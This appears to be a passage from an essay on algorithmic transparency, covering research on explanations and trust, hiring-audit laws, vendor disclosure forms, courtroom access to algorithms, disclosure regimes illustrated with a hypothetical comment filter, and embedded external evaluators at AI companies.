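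Explanations that help people judge when to rely on an algorithm should also help them make better decisions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments in which people chose between two answers, such as whether a case belonged in a category. People who received an AI prediction with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people without any help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received the prediction alone. If participants' scores had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the explanation would add less than one percentage point.

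Even that estimate may be too high, because the gain from explanations was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the experiments with the lowest risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with the highest. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Most of the benefit therefore came from the prediction, and a firm could reasonably doubt that adding explanations would make its staff much more accurate.

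Haag's results concern explanations of individual predictions, such as which facts counted most. Publishing how often an algorithm is right may do more to calibrate trust than these explanations do. In one part of *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), 196 people rated two machine-learning models after seeing percentage figures for each. They trusted the better model more, by about 0.7 standard deviations. Seeing figures for both models made the comparison easy, but a bank's customers usually have no second algorithm to compare with the one that scored them.

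Warnings about an algorithm's weaknesses can also affect trust, though probably less than experience does. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 British adults 15 images of skin lesions. Each came with an AI estimate of how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for the estimate's reliability, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the estimate. Participants received different introductions, one of which warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's answer.

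Only this warning reliably affected how closely participants' ratings of individual predictions tracked the AI's performance. The set of images a participant happened to see mattered much more than the introduction. Participants did not get steadily better at judging the AI over the 15 cases, and they hardly distinguished between trusting a prediction and thinking it accurate. To find out whether trust is calibrated, researchers therefore have to compare it with the system's actual results, as Ventura and colleagues did, rather than only ask people how much they trust the system.

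Someone who uses a system every day, such as a loan officer, can see some of its mistakes. A refused borrower sees one decision and may never learn whether it was right, so published error rates matter more to the borrower.

### Admitting that AI did the work

The most discouraging evidence for transparency is that people who admit to using AI are trusted less. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people in total. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an article from the researchers' university, reports that trust fell by 16% among students who learned that a professor had used AI for grading, 18% among investors whose firm disclosed AI use in its advertisements, and 20% among clients of graphic designers. Softer wording, such as saying that a human had reviewed the AI's work, did not prevent the fall.

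Those people lost trust in a person or a firm, not in an algorithm. They had expected a person to do the work and learned that a machine had done some of it. According to Glessmer (2025), who writes about university teaching, Schilke and Reimann argue that learning this makes people trust the person even less than they would trust an AI system doing the same task alone. A follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, found that people who disclosed using AI seemed less committed and less authentic, and that their way of working seemed less normal.

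If a customer already knows that a bank's computer scored their application, explaining how the score works doesn't reveal that a person avoided the job, so these experiments are a poor reason to withhold the explanation. They are more relevant to the lowest level of disclosure, which is saying only that an organisation uses an algorithm. If readers of the news site in the workshop believe that human moderators read every comment, announcing the filter could reduce their trust in the site. This kind of disclosure tells competitors almost nothing, but it may be among the riskiest for a firm's reputation.

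A bare label can also mislead. The Debrief describes an experiment in which 433 people rated eight posts on subjects such as heart health and food safety, some with a label stating that AI had generated them. The label made accurate posts seem less credible and often made false ones seem more credible. It did not indicate whether a post was accurate, so readers had to guess what AI authorship implied.

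Keeping quiet is also risky, because Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even further when someone else exposed the use of AI. If disclosure lowers trust in a firm by 16 points, roughly matching the professor's 16%, and exposure would lower it by 30 (an invented figure), the expected loss from silence is 30 points multiplied by the chance of exposure. Silence is then better for the firm's reputation if that chance is below about 53%. A firm with loyal staff and few curious customers might risk it, but one whose employees talk to journalists probably shouldn't.

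Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Trust would still fall if a law required disclosure, but the law would also apply to competitors, so an honest firm would be less likely to lose customers to one that kept quiet. Trust fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. The drop may shrink as AI becomes more familiar, though the researchers treat this as an open question in their article for the University of Arizona.

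### Whether the evidence justifies silence

Short, clear explanations tend to build trust among people who want to understand a decision, particularly a disappointing one. The effect is usually modest, and researchers have mostly measured what people say rather than what they do. The evidence that transparency changes customers' behaviour is much weaker. The robo-adviser's charts had little effect, and although downloads rose after researchers added model cards, the correlation was only moderate. The claim that transparency builds trust is mostly false when someone merely admits to using AI.

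A firm could reasonably cite Tapestry's experience when deciding what to show employees who make hundreds of quick decisions. It might show the recommendation first and give the reasons to anyone who asks. But the experiment gives the firm no reason to withhold the algorithm's design from an auditor, who isn't deciding how much stock to send to a store.

A firm that withholds error rates because they would reduce trust implies that people trust its algorithm more than they would if they knew how well it worked. The firm may sometimes be right that people would misread the figures. If a comment filter blocks 5% of legitimate comments, readers may be alarmed, even though the moderators it replaced blocked 8%. The firm can address this by publishing both figures. But if the moderators blocked only 2%, the alarm would be justified.

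Trust matters least for people who had no choice about the algorithm. A borrower who is refused a loan and receives a full explanation may trust the bank less, perhaps because it shows that the bank used an old address or counted the same debt twice. The bank would do badly on a survey of trust, but the borrower could now ask it to correct the mistake.

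## Does disclosure make firms answerable?

A borrower who finds a mistake can ask the bank to correct it, but the bank may refuse or never reply. In 2007 Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, set out what it takes to hold someone to account. An actor, such as the bank, has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a customer. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

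Publishing information is only part of making a firm answerable. Suppose a bank announces that its algorithm wrongly refuses 12% of creditworthy women and 6% of creditworthy men. Anyone can now judge the bank, but it does not have to answer questions about the difference or reduce it. A regulator that can fine banks but never sees their error rates has the opposite problem, because it cannot tell which banks to fine.

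Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that people can see inside an algorithm without understanding it or being able to change it, and that exposing a harmful practice achieves little if nobody who sees it has the power to act. This is an argument against relying on transparency alone, and it gives firms no reason to keep secrets. But it does mean a disclosure rule should be judged partly by what people can do with the information.

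### What vendors tell city governments

A public body that buys software should be in a strong position to demand answers, because it can refuse to sign the contract. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments formed in 2023, wrote the AI FactSheet for this purpose. The form has 23 open-ended questions for vendors about matters such as a system's purpose, training data and performance. The coalition, which now has more than 600 public-sector members, keeps completed sheets in a public, searchable registry.

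In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed sheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 for how much they revealed.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 sheets earned full marks for this. On training data, 22 sheets earned the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images", and another that it had collected its data with proprietary methods. Even the better answers rarely specified whose records the vendor had used. For example, the vendor of a tool for reviewing building permits wrote that it had trained the tool on municipalities' old project files, but did not name the municipalities.

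Twenty-one sheets gave no performance results, though eighteen of these mentioned a measure, such as accuracy. Other vendors gave a figure without describing the test behind it, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A city can't tell from this whether the system would be right 90% of the time for its own residents. Some vendors answered the question about performance with a sales argument, such as how much time the product would save on writing reports.

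The interviews help explain the gaps. Several vendors saw the sheet as advertising, which is understandable because the coalition publishes it in a searchable registry. They also worried about competitors. American public-records laws let anyone request documents that an agency holds, and one vendor warned that "what you're putting in could get right into your competitor's hands". Another would not describe the company's methods because "that's our edge". Small firms without legal departments worried most.

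Cities complicate the usual answer to the competitor objection, which is to disclose to a narrower audience. Unlike a private auditor, a city may be unable to promise confidentiality, because it may have to release what it receives. Public-records laws generally exempt trade secrets, but a vendor can't be sure that an official will apply the exemption correctly. A city may therefore learn more about a vendor's methods from a supervised demonstration than from a form.

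Fear of competitors doesn't explain the missing test results as well, because a competitor can't copy a product from its error rate. Vendors may have feared that a customer would later hold them to a published error rate, and Kuehnert and colleagues list legal risk among the pressures on vendors. Some may never have run a proper test. Others build on models from companies such as OpenAI and can't describe training data they have never seen.

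Some buyers didn't ask for much either. A finance specialist at one small city told the researchers that how the AI worked didn't matter as long as it solved the problem. The coalition mainly checks whether a sheet is complete and leaves each government to judge whether the answers are accurate.

Kuehnert and colleagues still think the sheets are useful for starting a conversation. If a vendor writes that it controls bias through "a mandatory human review process", an official can ask who does the reviewing and how often they overrule the system. A privacy specialist at another city recalled a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the city not to use them as a "gotcha". The researchers advise governments not to rely on the sheets for technical evaluation, and to add independent audits, trials and advice from other cities that have bought the same product.

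That advice fits Bovens's account, since a conversation lets the forum ask questions. But the evidence that these conversations lead to fuller disclosure comes from what participants said about them. The researchers, who were also volunteers in the coalition, did not compare purchases with and without a sheet. Timing also matters, because a vendor has a strong reason to answer follow-up questions while the city is still deciding but a much weaker one after the city has signed a five-year contract.

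### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 looks much closer to full accountability. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

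The audit centres on a figure called the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, their selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and by November 2024 had found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software would fall under the law.

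Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law or is exempt from it. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a human judgement. An employer can therefore score every applicant by software, decide that its recruiters' opinions count for slightly more, and conclude that it needs no audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this "unfettered discretion". The original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools, as PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports, but the final version was narrower.

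The published audits also reveal less than they appear to. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer with an impact ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it publishes the figure. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. And many applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose an audit counts 100 men and 100 women, and the tool advanced 50 of the men and 42 of the women. The ratio is 0.84, which looks acceptable. But if another 50 women didn't state their sex and the tool advanced only ten of them, the true rate for women is 52 out of 150, and the ratio falls to 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often conceal a ratio below 0.8.

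In the 13 distinct audit reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair. But an employer that expects a low ratio has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it, because publishing that ratio on its website would help a rejected applicant sue.

The city has done little to find out which employers are covered. It relied on complaints, but an applicant who never received a notice would probably not know there was anything to complain about. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of them never reached the right department. City officials had reviewed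 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

Both sets of reviewers read the same public documents, yet they disagreed about those 32 audits. The officials had not consulted the city's own technology office, and more disclosure would not have helped them much without the expertise to understand it.

The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and asking employers to demonstrate their tools. It has since gained money, staff and a data analysis division under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the city asks. Tougher enforcement could make more employers publish audits, but employers could still argue that their tools fall outside the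 definition unless the city changes the rules.

### Three gaps in training-data disclosure

California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act both require developers to publish summaries of their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three fallacies behind such rules. Two of the researchers also work on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so the criticism comes from people who want more disclosure.

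The first fallacy is the specification gap, meaning that the law asks for information that can't achieve its stated purpose.

| Who is asking, and what they want to know | What a summary can tell them | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| A novelist: did the developer use my book? | Whether the data includes copyrighted work | A yes-or-no search of the data |
| A private person: did it use my name or photographs? | Whether the data includes personal information | The same kind of search |
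| An auditor: does the data represent the population? | Where the data came from and how the developer collected it | A large random sample, or all the data |
| A researcher: had the model already seen the test questions? | How the developer cleaned the data | A search for those questions |

No current law requires developers to offer the search. It would reveal much less than publishing the whole dataset, although a competitor could learn something by running thousands of searches, so a developer might limit the number. Even full access to the data would not be enough to tell whether a model treats groups fairly, because a developer can give some examples more weight than others during training. A model may therefore treat groups fairly despite unrepresentative data, or unfairly despite representative data.

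The second is the enforcement gap between what companies must disclose and what anyone can check. Shen and colleagues use food labels as a warning, since campaigners often ask for "nutrition facts" for AI. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up this sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

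Training data is harder to check than the vitamin content of food. An inspector can buy a tin of soup and test it, but nobody can tell from a finished model whether people consented to the use of their data. Even if a model reproduces a passage word for word, that exact passage may not have been in its training data, because the model can piece the text together from fragments.

The penalties also differ greatly. Breaching the AI Act's transparency rules can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, while breaching AB 2013 would probably cost at most $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books may face a far more expensive copyright lawsuit, so it could reasonably decide that a vague summary is the cheaper risk.

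The third is the impact gap. A truthful and useful disclosure changes a company's conduct only if readers understand it, have an alternative, and put enough pressure on the company by choosing it. A reader who objects to copyrighted training data may find that every good writing model was trained on it. Companies can also respond in unintended ways. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because a company is less likely to face a penalty for declaring too much than too little. A developer could similarly declare that its data "may include" everything.

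Shen and colleagues recommend that each disclosure rule serve one clear purpose, that developers report in a standard format, and that legislators write the rules for journalists, researchers and charities who can interpret the data for everyone else. The food comparison is suggestive, but it can't show how training-data summaries will work, because AB 2013 took effect only in the month the paper came out. A summary could still give someone a lead. For instance, a newspaper that learns which years a developer's data covers can decide whether it's worth asking a court for more information.

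### When the firm holds the proof

Asking a court for further disclosure is often difficult. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a Catch-22 in which a person harmed by an algorithm must show why they need to inspect it, but often can't show this without inspecting it. The paper calls the result the "privatization of proof", because the company that holds the evidence can demand this justification.

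TrueAllele is a program that estimates how likely it is that a suspect's DNA is in a mixed sample. Defendants have sought its source code in 24 proceedings, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. In a 2015 California case, the court reasoned that the defence had a weaker claim to need the code because its expert already understood the program's method. But an expert who didn't understand the method would presumably have struggled to explain why the code mattered.

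A description of a method can't reveal a mistake in the program that carries it out. Defence lawyers in New Jersey who wanted to see the code of TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program, could prove this only because a court had earlier forced the disclosure of the code of a similar program, FST. An audit of that code found that FST left out some of the less informative DNA locations, which could overstate the likelihood of guilt. Nothing in FST's documentation had revealed this. In 2021 the New Jersey appeals court ordered the disclosure of TrueAllele's code under a protective order. TrueAllele's developer had previously offered access only if the defence's expert took handwritten notes alone, worked under video surveillance and accepted an automatic $1 million liability for a breach.

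Civil claimants face similar obstacles. Job applicants are suing Workday for discrimination over software that helps employers screen candidates. They asked for the data Workday had used to check for bias, and the court accepted its answer that none existed. Workday withheld its internal audits as confidential legal work. It also withheld records of who had applied and who had advanced, arguing that they belonged to its customers, although they were on its own servers. But it agreed to hand over the training data for one of its models and documents about how another tool works.

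Patients' families suing the insurer UnitedHealth got further by relying on the company's promise. They allege that an algorithm called nH Predict effectively decided whether elderly patients would receive care after leaving hospital, although the patients' policies said that clinical staff and physicians would decide. The court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how the tool works and whether it was meant to replace physicians' judgement, but not its source code, rules or data. Claimants may be able to prove a broken promise without the code, but to prove that a formula is biased they usually need at least the chance to test it.

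Cen and colleagues chose most of their cases because the cases were important, so they can't say how often good claims fail for lack of evidence. But they usefully point out, in discussing remedies, that one kind of access can often replace another. For example, a claimant who can run thousands of invented applications through a hiring tool may not need to read its code.

One proposal is a three-step test for judges deciding on a claimant's request for access. The judge first asks whether the company has evidence that the claimant lacks and that could prove the claim. Next, the judge works out the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the alleged harm, and compares its benefits and risks with those of the access requested. Finally, the company may offer a safer alternative that would serve the claimant equally well.

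In the second step, the judge compares the ratio of benefit to risk for each form of access. The benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access, and the risk is the company's possible loss multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, supervised testing of a hiring tool is the least access that would be enough. Its benefit to the applicants is $200,000 and it has a 1% chance of exposing a secret worth $2 million, so the risk is $20,000 and the ratio is 10. Access to the source code has a benefit of $1 million but a 20% chance of exposing the secret, so the risk is $400,000 and the ratio is 2.5. The judge would therefore allow the testing and refuse the code.

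Trade secrecy would then weigh against disclosure but no longer rule it out. The weakness is that the company knows far more than the judge about what its secret is worth and how easily it could leak, so it could win by exaggerating both. Even then, the claimant could ask for the lowest level of access, which always passes the second step.

### How disclosure changed a budget tool in Idaho

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the plaintiffs did get the evidence. Idaho's health department used a statistical formula to set annual budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities. When the formula cut their budgets, the department did not explain why. Several of them sued in 2012, and the case became a class action on behalf of everyone affected.

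The court ordered the department to reveal the tool's training data, the weight of each factor, the constant added to every result, and the inputs and outputs for each person. The claimants also asked for records of tests for accuracy and bias. The department had none, because it had never tested the tool. Its lawyers had also advised it to stop any testing or improvement during the case, a kind of caution that fear of lawsuits can produce.

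The remaining commercial obstacle was a publisher's copyright in a questionnaire that supplied much of the information for the formula. The department had stopped people from using the questionnaire in their appeals because the publisher objected. The court decided that the danger of wrongly cutting someone's care outweighed the publisher's possible loss. It ordered a plan to let people see and use the relevant parts under a protective order.

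In March 2016 the court ruled that the tool violated the constitutional right to fair procedure, and ordered the department to redesign it and test its accuracy regularly. The department also had to give people written standards, proper notice, help from a representative and the materials used to calculate their budgets, so that they could challenge future decisions without another class action.

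Each stage depended on more than disclosure, and publishing the same figures on a government website might have changed nothing. The claimants had lawyers who could use the data, a judge who could compel answers, and a legal right that the department had violated. An injunction, upheld on appeal in 2015, gave them some protection while they waited.

The Idaho case was also easier than many. The state had built the tool itself, so no vendor was defending a product, and the formula was simple enough for outsiders to follow. In Houston, where a private company owned the formula, the teachers' expert saw part of the code under a protective order but still couldn't reproduce their scores, because each score depended on data about every other teacher. The teachers' settlement only limited how the district could use the scores, while the people in Idaho won a court order to fix the tool.

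## Weighing the objections against the benefits

A judge in Idaho decided that disabled people's need to check their budgets outweighed a publisher's copyright. Most disputes over algorithms never reach a judge, so someone else has to decide when an objection should prevent disclosure. Lawmakers can leave the choice to the firm, make it depend on how well the algorithm works, or list topics on which every firm must publish information.

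The comment filter from the New York University workshop can show how these approaches differ. Suppose the news site built the filter itself, using old comments that its moderators had approved or blocked. Readers comment in English and Spanish. Only the engineers and a few managers know that the filter exists, and a reader whose comment disappears gets no explanation.

### When the firm decides

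Bell and colleagues wrote their playbook mainly for organisations that can choose how much to disclose. They advise a firm to list its algorithms, work out whom each one affects and what those people want to know, and then design disclosures to match. They concede that transparency conflicts with protecting intellectual property, and recommend disclosing pieces of the algorithm that would not let anyone rebuild the whole. For example, if an algorithm makes decisions in several layers, the firm could explain only one. If it uses a hundred factors, the firm could name three to five, or give broad categories.

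The news site could easily follow this advice. If its filter has one layer for spam and another for abuse, the site could keep the spam layer secret and say that the abuse layer checks mainly for threats, insults and the commenter's past violations. That would give readers some idea why their comments disappeared without giving a competitor enough information to build a filter.

The site would also have to keep track of what it had already released. It might name the factors in January, describe how it cleans data at a conference in March and mention its software in a job advertisement in June. Each piece could be harmless alone, but a competitor who collected all three could learn a good deal.

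Bell and colleagues also suggest differential privacy, a technique for publishing patterns in a dataset without exposing individual records, usually by adding a little random noise to the published figures. It helps protect commenters but does less for trade secrets. If the site reports that about 31% of blocked comments contained links, the noise hides whether any particular reader's comment was among them, but a competitor still learns the pattern.

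The biggest weakness of this approach is that the firm chooses which pieces to show. Suppose the filter was trained on very few Spanish comments and often flags harmless ones as abuse. The site could truthfully list threats, insults and past violations as the main factors without mentioning language. Spanish-speaking readers would then think they understood the filter, but would know less about their own situation than if they had been suspicious.

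The firm also has little reason to count other people's losses. If readers post 20,000 legitimate Spanish comments a month and the filter blocks 15% of them, compared with 4% of legitimate English ones, it blocks 2,200 more Spanish comments than it would at the English rate. The site might lose only a few subscribers as a result, so a manager could follow the playbook conscientiously and still conclude that measuring the problem wasn't worth the time. Leaving the decision to the firm works better for an algorithm that sets how many newspapers to print, because the firm itself bears most of the losses from mistakes.

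### Publishing the error rates first

Cofone and Strandburg start from this conflict of interest. Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more about the work and may have different aims. A homeowner who hires a builder has this problem, because the builder can do poor work inside the walls, where the homeowner can't see it.

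Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and an organisation that makes important decisions about people as its agent. This obviously describes a government agency, but they extend it to private lenders, employers and landlords, because laws such as those against discrimination give them duties to the public as well as to their owners. Such a firm may put too little effort into accuracy where outsiders can't see the difference, or work hardest on the mistakes that people notice. It can then use secrecy to hide the result.

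A comment filter is a borderline case, since a news site generally has no duty to publish anyone's comments. But it is a simple example of how the test works.

The site would begin by publishing its error rates for each group, the share of each group's comments that it blocks, and how it calculated these figures. None of this would help a competitor copy the filter or a spammer evade it. If the figures looked bad, a rebuttable presumption would require the site to justify them or disclose more. Further disclosures could come in stages, for example the sources of the training data, then the design, then parts of the code.

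The table gives invented error rates for five possible filters.

| Filter | Legitimate comments blocked (English, Spanish) | Abusive comments published (English, Spanish) | What the site would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1%, 1% | 2%, 2% | Little more, and it has a good case for keeping the design secret |
| Poor | 40%, 40% | 45%, 45% | Justify using the filter at all, or disclose a great deal |
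| Overcautious | 20%, 20% | 3%, 3% | Explain why it accepts so many wrongly blocked comments |
| Worse in Spanish | 4%, 15% | 4%, 15% | Explain the gap, and disclose more if the explanation fails |
| Harsh in Spanish, lenient in English | 3%, 17% | 17%, 3% | Meet the strongest presumption that something is wrong |

The site may be able to justify a poor filter. For example, moderators might read everything it blocks, or the site might have received violent threats and reasonably prefer an overcautious filter. But the site has to give that justification, so readers no longer have to prove a fault in a system they cannot inspect.

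The last filter would look fair if the site published only one error rate. If each language has equal numbers of legitimate and abusive comments, the filter gets 10% of them wrong in both. Yet it wrongly removes legitimate comments by Spanish speakers and leaves up abusive ones by English speakers. Cofone and Strandburg point to the same pattern in COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. It made about as many errors for Black defendants as for white ones, but its errors more often counted against Black defendants and in favour of white ones.

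The test also weakens the argument about competitors when a firm's filter has high error rates. Competitors might want to copy an accurate filter, which may well have taken a large investment to build, but a poor one contains little worth copying. Other developers might also improve on a poor filter if they could see what was wrong with it. A firm with such a filter therefore has a much weaker case for secrecy.

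Some firms would reply that they don't know their error rates. Cofone and Strandburg regard that as a failing, and suggest that policymakers might stop a firm from using an important algorithm whose error rates it has never measured. Even without error rates, the shares of comments blocked are available. If the filter blocks 9% of English comments and 24% of Spanish ones, that difference alone would require an explanation.

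Measuring the errors need not take long. Two bilingual moderators could each review 500 comments in each language without seeing the filter's decisions. At a minute per comment, this would take them about 33 hours in total. If 400 of the Spanish comments were legitimate and the filter had blocked 15% of those, the true share of legitimate Spanish comments it blocks would probably be between about 11.5% and 18.5%. That is precise enough to show a problem if the English rate is 4%.

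The strongest objection is that error rates can differ between groups even when nobody has been careless or biased. Suppose a filter sorts English and Spanish comments into "risky" and "safe" and blocks the risky ones. In both languages, 60% of the risky comments and 10% of the safe ones are abusive, so the labels mean the same thing in each. But English commenters argue more, and the filter labels 400 of every 1,000 English comments risky, compared with 100 of every 1,000 in Spanish.

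| Per 1,000 comments | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate comments | 700 | 850 |
| Legitimate comments blocked | 160 (23%) | 40 (5%) |
| Abusive comments | 300 | 150 |
| Abusive comments published | 60 (20%) | 90 (60%) |

The filter now looks harsh in English and lenient in Spanish, although it treats equally risky comments alike. The developer of COMPAS defended its tool on similar grounds. Because the presumption can be rebutted, the site could answer by publishing how many of the comments it blocks are abusive in each language. Error rates cannot settle whether that answer is good enough. Someone still has to decide whether it is fair that a polite English commenter is nearly five times as likely as a polite Spanish one to lose a comment because other English commenters are rude.

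A filter can also be biased despite good error figures. If moderators have always judged Spanish comments more harshly, a filter that copies them perfectly will appear to make no mistakes when the site checks it against their past decisions. Cofone and Strandburg therefore go too far in writing that equal error rates make it reasonable to conclude that an algorithm is unbiased. That conclusion is reasonable only if the firm measured the errors against sound judgements, so the moderators in the example should review the comments afresh.

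### A list of topics for every firm

A legislature could avoid arguing about each algorithm by deciding in advance which topics firms' disclosures must cover. Bommasani and colleagues took this approach for the most capable AI models in a report that California Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. They ask what developers should disclose and who could best use the information. Their priorities include how developers acquire data, manage risks, secure their models and test them before release, and what effects the models have afterwards.

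For most of these topics they favour disclosure to the public over officials, because governments have limited resources and citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm. They argue that a disclosure rule best balances transparency against competition and security when it has a definite purpose and someone can act on the information.

Disclosure does much more competitive harm on some of these topics than on others. A developer that publishes the results of its risk tests, or the number of people its product has harmed, tells competitors little about how to build the product. How it acquires data is more sensitive, as xAI argued in its lawsuit against California. Disclosing security measures carries a different risk, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help thieves as well as customers.

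The balance also depends on how much detail the rule demands. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI named only broad sources of data for its o3 and o4-mini models, much as it did in its summary for California, and scored zero on disclosing how it acquires data. A law could therefore require companies to address the topic, and readers and competitors could still learn almost nothing from the answer.

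Bommasani and colleagues support their case with the example of tobacco companies, which publicly emphasised doubt about the harms of smoking while their own research confirmed them. The companies' 1998 settlement with American states led to payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over the next 25 years. From this they argue that if companies publish their safety practices and outsiders verify them, those with good practices should face less risk in court and those with poor ones more. This partly answers the objection that disclosure invites lawsuits, but only for firms that have behaved well.

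The tobacco comparison is a strong argument for publishing the results of risk tests but a much weaker one for publishing data sources. The companies hid what they knew about harm, and nobody needed their recipes to learn that cigarettes caused cancer. Bommasani and colleagues also chose cases in which secrecy turned out badly, so we cannot tell from them how often secrecy protects a useful invention.

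The main objection to any fixed list of disclosure topics is that it treats a developer with one unusually good source of data the same as a developer that uses what everyone else uses. But a list is easy to apply, and firms know in advance what they must disclose. A legislature could keep these advantages by requiring firms to publish information on the topics that reveal little and disclose the sensitive ones to a smaller audience.

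### Showing the algorithm to a few people

Regulators, courts and auditors can see information that the firm keeps from its competitors. A regulator can demand documents even if the firm is unwilling. A court can restrict evidence to the lawyers and experts in a case, and judge how much anyone else needs to know. An auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, study the algorithm and publish conclusions. For private firms, Cofone and Strandburg think review by an expert agency makes the most sense, but they also see a place for independent auditors if someone pays attention to who funds them.

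AI companies have recently gone further and brought evaluators into their offices. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, much the same access as employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions.

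A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

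Critics think OpenAI promised more. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said evaluators would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same complaint but welcomes the programme, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it. The programme's voluntary basis is also a weakness, because the company can decide not to renew the evaluators' access.

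Insiders can learn things that no published document would contain. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch some dangers that arise while the company is still training the model or using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, as they do at the news site. An outsider could post test comments and see which ones vanished, but only someone inside would find out that an editor had tightened the filter the week before an election.

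METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), one of its first reports from inside the company, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a clear example of the objection about competitors. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

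Confidentiality also didn't stop METR from disagreeing with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic removed nothing from an earlier review, although that review's stricter terms allowed the company to veto all of it (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers had based it only on the company's internal risk report. METR's later team saw much more, so there was more that Anthropic wanted to keep from competitors. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how open a company has been.

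### What the public loses

Outsiders can't check insiders' reasoning without seeing the evidence. This matters most where experts could interpret the evidence differently, and METR writes that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Because readers can't see that material, they have to choose whether to believe METR or Anthropic about the threshold.

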